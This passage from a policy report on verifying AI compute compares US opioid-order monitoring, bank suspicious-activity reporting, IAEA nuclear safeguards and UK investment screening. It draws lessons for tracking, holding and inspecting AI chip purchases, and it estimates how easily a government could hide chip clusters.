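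Computing capacity is harder to estimate from outside when its owner is trying to hide it. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart judge that a government could probably conceal a cluster of 5,000 chips, which needs about 6 MW, as much power as 5,500 American homes. Roughly 500 existing data centres have more than 10 MW, so the cluster would not need a new building. Twenty such clusters would hold 100,000 chips and might share one large training run. Scher and Thiergart therefore prefer to track chips from the factory, with data-centre monitoring as a supplement.

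MIRI's assessment, described earlier, is somewhat more optimistic. Both are verbal judgements without a probability attached, but simple arithmetic shows how much the probability would matter. Suppose a government hides 20 clusters and investigators have the same independent chance of finding each one:

| Chance of finding each cluster | Chance of finding at least one |
| --- | --- |
| 1% | 18% |
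| 5% | 64% |
| 20% | 99% |

Splitting the chips across 20 sites makes each site harder to detect but gives investigators 20 chances to find one. Treating those chances as independent probably overstates the odds of finding a site, since a disguise that works in one building may work in all of them. But an informer who knows the whole programme could reveal every site at once.

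## Comparison with other fields: regimes that watch and stop transactions

No government has yet run a permanent system to monitor AI chips, but several have monitored other kinds of transactions for decades, with powers to stop some of them. Four of these regimes are similar enough to learn from: US control of opioid orders, banks' reports of suspicious transactions, nuclear safeguards, and the UK's screening of investments for national security.

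### Opioid orders in the United States

Under the Controlled Substances Act of 1970, everyone who makes, distributes or dispenses prescription opioids must register with the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA). About 1,250 manufacturers and distributors report more than 72 million transactions to it each year, according to GAO's *Drug Control* (2020), an audit for Congress. Most of their reports are due quarterly.

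Sellers must also watch their customers, report suspicious orders to DEA and refuse to fill them. An order is suspicious if it is unusually large, unusually frequent or far from the customer's normal pattern. If DEA can show an imminent danger to the public, it can issue an immediate suspension order, which stops a company or doctor from handling controlled drugs. Its slower tool is an order to show cause, which requires the recipient to explain why it should keep its registration but lets it keep handling the drugs in the meantime.

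DEA had a sales register, a trigger and a power to stop trade, but these did not prevent the opioid epidemic. Between 2007 and 2012, wholesalers shipped 780 million painkillers to West Virginia, according to a newspaper investigation cited in the Federal Register (2020). That is more than 400 for every resident. DEA also limits national production each year, and it raised the limit for oxycodone from 34,482 kg in 2002 to 153,750 kg in 2013.

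The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *Review of the Drug Enforcement Administration’s Regulatory and Enforcement Efforts* (2019) found that the sales data arrived too late to be much use. Some companies reported monthly and others quarterly, so DEA often waited a year for a complete set. Analysts prepared their 2017 leads in 2018, and problems that emerged in 2018 would not show up until 2019. A chip monitor with the same delay might learn of a large purchase only after the buyer had finished training a model on the chips.

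Reports of suspicious orders should have been faster. DEA built a database for them in 2008, but it held reports from only eight of the roughly 1,400 companies with a duty to report. The others sent theirs to local field offices, as the regulation required. When the inspector general's staff asked several offices for these reports, nobody could find them. GAO later learned that field offices kept some reports in paper folders.

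Many of the reports would not have helped much. Some distributors sent month-end lists of "excessive purchases" after they had shipped the drugs. Others named their largest customers, or reported an order and filled it anyway. DEA's definition was vague, and a distributor that refused an order lost the sale.

DEA also used its strongest power less and less, as these figures from the DOJ Office of the Inspector General show:

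| Fiscal years | Immediate suspension orders | Average per year | Orders to show cause, average per year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2008–2009 | 52 | 26 | 62 |
| 2010–2012 | 142 | 47 | 62 |
| 2013–2017 | 43 | 9 | 54 |

Suspensions fell partly because two large operations against Florida pain clinics ended in 2012. Florida accounted for 65 of the 142 suspensions in the middle period, but the other states still had about 26 a year, three times as many as afterwards.

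A court case probably contributed to the decline too. In February 2012 a judge temporarily blocked DEA from suspending Cardinal Health, a large distributor. He ruled for DEA later that month, after it submitted evidence it had first left out, but he criticised how it presented its cases. A DEA manager said suspensions began to "slow down" after that. DEA's investigators and lawyers also worked together so badly that investigators became reluctant to bring cases. Congress raised the standard of proof in April 2016, after most of the decline had happened.

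DEA's head was also slow to make final decisions, taking an average of 302 days after an administrative judge had made a recommendation on an order to show cause. The company or doctor could keep trading in the meantime. Field offices had little time to follow leads because they had to complete a fixed schedule of routine inspections. One office went outside its work plan to pursue pharmacies dispensing very large amounts, and persuaded 134 registrants to give up their registrations. A chip monitor that inspected quiet buyers at random, as suggested earlier, would need separate staff for urgent cases.

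DEA has since improved its analysis. It deployed a new data platform in February 2021, and GAO now lists all four of its recommendations as implemented. Sending every suspicious-order report to headquarters took longer, and the DOJ Office of the Inspector General still listed its recommendation to do so as open in February 2024, more than four years after making it.

One DEA tool would be worth copying for compute. Since 2018, it has let a distributor look up how many other distributors supply a customer and how much each sold to that customer in the previous six months. A similar tool could let a cloud company check how much a customer was renting from other cloud companies. Showing only the total would reveal less about those companies' business than separate figures would.

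The seller's duty to refuse suspicious orders would also apply to chip sales, preferably with a deadline for resolving the suspicion. In 2020 the DEA proposed giving distributors seven days to resolve their suspicions about an order, or else report and refuse it. A week is short for tracing the owners of a foreign data centre, but chip orders usually have long lead times, so a seller could have a month without delaying most deliveries.

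Suspension would work less well for AI chips than for drugs. A pharmacy that loses its supplier soon has nothing left to divert because patients use up the pills, but a data centre would still have its chips and could run them for years, including for customers in other countries. The DEA can also compare an area's drug purchases with its population. There is no similar benchmark for how much compute a company should need, and a tenfold increase in its purchases may just mean that it has found customers.

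### Suspicious-transaction reports from banks

US banks must file a suspicious activity report if they suspect that a transaction of $5,000 or more involves money laundering. They normally have 30 days to file after noticing the relevant facts, or 60 if they can't identify a suspect. In fiscal year 2023, banks and other financial companies filed about 4.6 million of these reports, or roughly 12,600 a day, with FinCEN, the Treasury bureau that collects them.

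A bank can refuse a suspicious payment or close the account, but it can also let the payment through and report it weeks later. Filing the report does not itself stop the payment. The bank is not allowed to tell the customer about the report.

Most alerts lead nowhere. The Bank Policy Institute, a lobby group for large US banks, surveyed 19 banks about their work in 2017. They reviewed around 16 million alerts and filed about 640,000 reports. Among the banks that kept track, the median share of reports that led to a follow-up inquiry from law enforcement was 4%. Combining the two figures gives a rough idea of the odds:

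- 640,000 ÷ 16 million = 4% of alerts became reports.
- 4% × 4% = 0.16%, or one follow-up for every 625 alerts.

The banks spent about $2.4 billion on this and related work, such as sanctions checks, or about $3,750 for each report filed. They have an interest in making the system look wasteful, and the 4% understates how often the reports are useful because investigators can search them without contacting the bank. But Europol, the EU's police agency, similarly found in 2017 that authorities in Europe investigated only about 10% of such reports further, a share that had not changed since 2006.

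Part of the reason is that the crime is rare, as in the earlier base-rate calculation. The penalties also encourage unnecessary reports. A bank risks a fine if it misses a launderer but pays nothing extra for a needless report, so it reports when in doubt. Cloud companies would do the same if a chip monitor penalized only missed reports.

The number of reports is also a poor measure of how much activity is monitored. TD Bank pleaded guilty in October 2024 to conspiring to launder money and failing to maintain adequate controls, and agreed to pay about $3 billion. According to the Justice Department, the bank had left 92% of its transaction volume out of automated monitoring for six years, including all domestic transfers of one common type between bank accounts. US chip reporting has a similar gap for chips installed in the United States.

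The UK has added a hold that lapses by default, like the hold on chips proposed earlier. A bank that suspects it is handling criminal money can ask the National Crime Agency for consent before going ahead. If the agency doesn't reply within seven working days, the bank can treat that as consent. If the agency refuses, the bank must normally hold the money for another 31 days while investigators decide whether to seek a court order, and a judge can extend that period.

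A chip monitor would have an easier job than FinCEN in some respects. Even if it received 10,000 notices a year, that would be 1/460 of FinCEN's total. Chips take weeks to deliver, while money can pass through several banks in a day. Chips also have serial numbers, whereas dollars in an account are interchangeable. But a buyer whose delivery is held learns that the monitor is suspicious, so a hold in 2024 would have tipped Megaspeed off early.

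Customer checks carry over better to rentals than to outright sales. A cloud provider, like a bank, sees activity for as long as the customer has an account and can cut off access. A seller may lose sight of the customer after delivery, and a check that was accurate at the time of sale can be wrong six months later.

### Nuclear safeguards

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries do not divert nuclear material from civil use to weapons. Countries report their stocks and any changes. Inspectors compare the reports with plant records, count and weigh the material, and take samples. They use seals and cameras between visits.

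The IAEA's trigger has two parts, a significant quantity and a timeliness goal. A significant quantity is roughly the amount of material from which a country might be able to make one bomb, allowing for losses in production. It is 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. The timeliness goal is how quickly inspectors should be able to detect that such an amount is missing, and it depends on how long a country would need to turn the material into weapon parts.

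The same reasoning gives an inspection interval for compute. The last column below shows how many H100s, at 40% utilisation, would complete a 10²⁵ FLOP training run between checks.

| Material | Approximate time to make weapon parts | Detection goal | Cluster that needs as long for 10²⁵ FLOP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Separated plutonium or highly enriched uranium | Days to weeks | 1 month | 9,750 H100s |
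| Plutonium in spent fuel | 1 to 3 months | 3 months | 3,250 H100s |
| Low-enriched uranium | 3 to 12 months | 1 year | 800 H100s |

By this measure, a yearly visit would be enough for a site with 800 H100s, while one with 9,750 would need monthly visits. Periodic visits would not work for the largest clusters. With 101,000 H100s, the run takes less than three days, so only continuous access to the operator's records would give any warning. The IAEA has a similar problem at large plants that separate plutonium, where it relies on permanent monitoring and the near-constant presence of inspectors.

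The IAEA's nuclear safeguards have had mixed results. Before the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors regularly visited Iraq's declared nuclear sites but missed a large secret programme elsewhere. The IAEA responded with the Additional Protocol of 1997, a voluntary agreement that gives inspectors more information and access to undeclared sites. The accounting worked in North Korea, where samples taken in 1992 showed that the country had separated plutonium more often than it admitted. When North Korea refused access to two waste sites, the IAEA's board reported it to the UN Security Council in April 1993, but the country went on to test its first bomb in 2006.

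Iran is a more recent example of the same weakness. The IAEA estimated that in June 2025 Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to as much as 60%. That contains up to 265 kg of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities. Inspectors had watched the stock grow for years but had no power to remove any of it. They lost access to it after Israel and the United States attacked Iran's nuclear sites that month. A detection goal gives other governments time to act, but the IAEA depends on those governments to do so.

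Counting chips should be easier than measuring plutonium. If a plant handles 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and its measurements are off by 1%, the error is 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. Chips come in whole units with serial numbers, so inspectors can check whether a site that should have 10,000 chips has all of them.

A full count of chips proves less than a full count of plutonium, though. Making a bomb takes plutonium out of its container and uses it up, whereas a chip that is still in its rack may have trained a dangerous model last month and can start another training run straight away. Regular counts could therefore detect diversion of chips, but inspectors would need to see logs or contracts to detect dangerous AI development.

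Another difference is that the amount of plutonium needed for a bomb hardly changes, while the compute needed for a given AI capability keeps falling. The IAEA has used its 8 kg threshold for decades, but a threshold for chips would soon be out of date unless the rules allowed quick revisions. An unexplained stock of separated plutonium is also alarming in itself because few civilian companies have any reason to own it, whereas thousands of companies have ordinary uses for AI chips.

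### The UK's investment screening

The UK's National Security and Investment Act 2021 is the closest of the four to the hold in the design studies. A buyer must notify the government before raising its stake above 25%, 50% or 75% in a company that works in one of 17 sensitive areas, which include AI, computing hardware and data infrastructure. The deal is legally void if completed without approval. Ministers can also call in other deals for review if they might threaten national security, normally up to five years afterwards. During a review, they can issue an interim order to stop the parties from doing anything that would make a later decision pointless, such as handing over sensitive technology.

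A final order can impose conditions on a deal, prohibit it or unwind it, according to the UK Government's *Notices of final orders under the National Security and Investment Act 2021* (2022).

The counts for the year to March 2026 come from law firms' summaries of the government's annual report:

| Stage | Number |
| --- | --- |
| Notifications received | 1,324 |
| Of these, mandatory | 1,135 |
| Notifications reviewed | 1,220 |
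| Notified deals called in | 54 |
| Other deals called in | 6 |
| Cleared after call-in | 44 |
| Withdrawn after call-in | 4 |
| Final orders | 9 |

Clifford Chance's *NSIA Annual Report 2025-26* (2026) gives the numbers of notifications, Bristows gives the numbers of reviews and call-ins, and Travers Smith's *NSI Act Annual Report 2026* (2026) gives the outcomes. Some reviews run from one year into the next, so the outcomes do not add up to the 60 call-ins.

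The government called in only 4.4% of the notifications it reviewed. It cleared about five called-in deals for each one that got a final order, far fewer than the 28 mistaken holds for each correct one in the earlier example. But the example counted a hold as correct if the deal was truly harmful, whereas a final order shows only that ministers saw a risk. One of the nine orders prohibited a deal and eight imposed conditions, according to White & Case's *UK FDI*. The conditions have included security requirements and a duty to tell the government before taking certain steps.

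Outsiders cannot easily judge whether the decisions were right. Dechert's *Insights from the Latest UK National Security and Investment Act Report* criticises the annual report for having no substantive commentary on individual decisions. Final orders fell from 17 to nine in a year while notifications rose by almost 16%. Buyers may have become more careful, ministers more lenient, or the extra deals may have been harmless.

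The regime's main weakness is the increase in notifications. The government received 865 in 2022–23 and 906 the following year, according to the UK Government's *National Security and Investment Act 2021*. The total has grown by more than half in three years. Norton Rose Fulbright's *NSI Act annual report 2025-26* reports concerns that the regime is too broad and that reviews start late. The government now takes an average of 11 working days to accept a notification, according to Goodwin's *UK National Security and Investment Regime* (2026), and the first review period of up to 30 working days begins only after that. A harmless deal can therefore wait about eight weeks. The largest AI data centre would grow by about 20% in that time, at the earlier estimate of 3.3 times a year.

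Complex deals take much longer. Paul, Weiss' *UK National Security and Investment Act 2025-26 Annual Report Published* gives the time from filing to decision as three and a half to four months, but also as about 110 working days, which is closer to five months. The firm adds that the government is making more use of information requests, which pause the legal time limit and so make it a weaker guarantee to buyers.

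Enforcement has been mild. The government identified 42 potential offences of completing a deal without approval and imposed no penalties, according to Mills & Reeve. It also received 42 applications for retrospective approval, so many of these buyers may have reported themselves. That would be a reason for leniency, and anyone monitoring chip purchases would also want honest companies to admit when they had failed to give notice.

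The Act's most useful feature for compute is that it applies to domestic buyers as well as foreign ones. Buyers with UK links were involved in 52% of call-ins and five of the nine final orders. Export controls largely don't apply to domestic buyers that keep their chips at home, but a monitor concerned about dangerous AI development by any buyer would have to cover them.

The trigger fits less well, because a company that orders ten times as many chips as last year has not changed hands and so has nothing to notify. The call-in power is wider than the duty to notify, because it also covers purchases of assets, including equipment. Ministers could in principle call in a very large chip order that raised a national security concern, but they would first have to hear about it. Only six of last year's 60 call-ins involved deals that nobody had notified. Planned reforms would extend mandatory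 notification for data centres and narrow it for AI. They should bring in more data-centre takeovers, but would not by themselves cover chip orders or capacity contracts.

Long reviews are also more damaging for chips than for shares, because chips become obsolete. If a chip has a useful life of four years, a five-month review that leaves it in a warehouse uses up about a tenth of that life. However, reversing a purchase would be easier, because reselling chips is simpler than splitting up a merged company. A domestic monitor could order the sale, but it could not undo any training the buyer had already done.

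### Why some regimes acted in time

The four regimes differ in what happens to a transaction while the authority is still making up its mind.

| Regime | While the authority decides |
| --- | --- |
| UK investment screening | A notifiable deal waits |
| UK bank consent | The payment waits, but goes ahead after seven working days of silence |
| US bank reports | The payment usually goes ahead |
| Opioid orders | The seller should stop the order; a company that DEA is trying to deregister usually keeps trading |
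| Nuclear safeguards | The country keeps the material |

An authority acts early almost automatically when transactions must wait for its approval. In the UK, a notified deal can't lawfully close until ministers approve it, so they don't have to be alert or brave to stop it from closing. The DEA, by contrast, had to notice a problem, gather evidence, persuade its own lawyers and risk losing in court before it could suspend anyone, and at each step it was easier to do nothing.

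BIS's handling of Megaspeed looks more like the DEA's record than the UK's, because shipments could continue until BIS chose to act. But under BIS's new licence requirement for five countries, most deliveries there must now wait for a decision.

Holding every transaction for review is practical only if there are few to review. The UK system handles 1,324 notifications a year and already draws complaints about delay. The US financial system could not function if each of the 4.6 million reports filed a year stopped a payment. A chip monitor would have to choose which orders to hold. As argued earlier, exports to unfamiliar buyers are better candidates for holding than domestic cloud contracts, which could go ahead as long as they are reported.

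DEA's figures also suggest that better data alone would not have been enough. Its sales reports were as slow in 2011, when it issued 59 immediate suspensions, as in 2015, when it issued five. In the years with many suspensions, its leaders had made Florida's pain clinics a priority and sent investigators there. Faster reports might have led investigators to the clinics sooner, but DEA's leaders would still have had to decide to send them.
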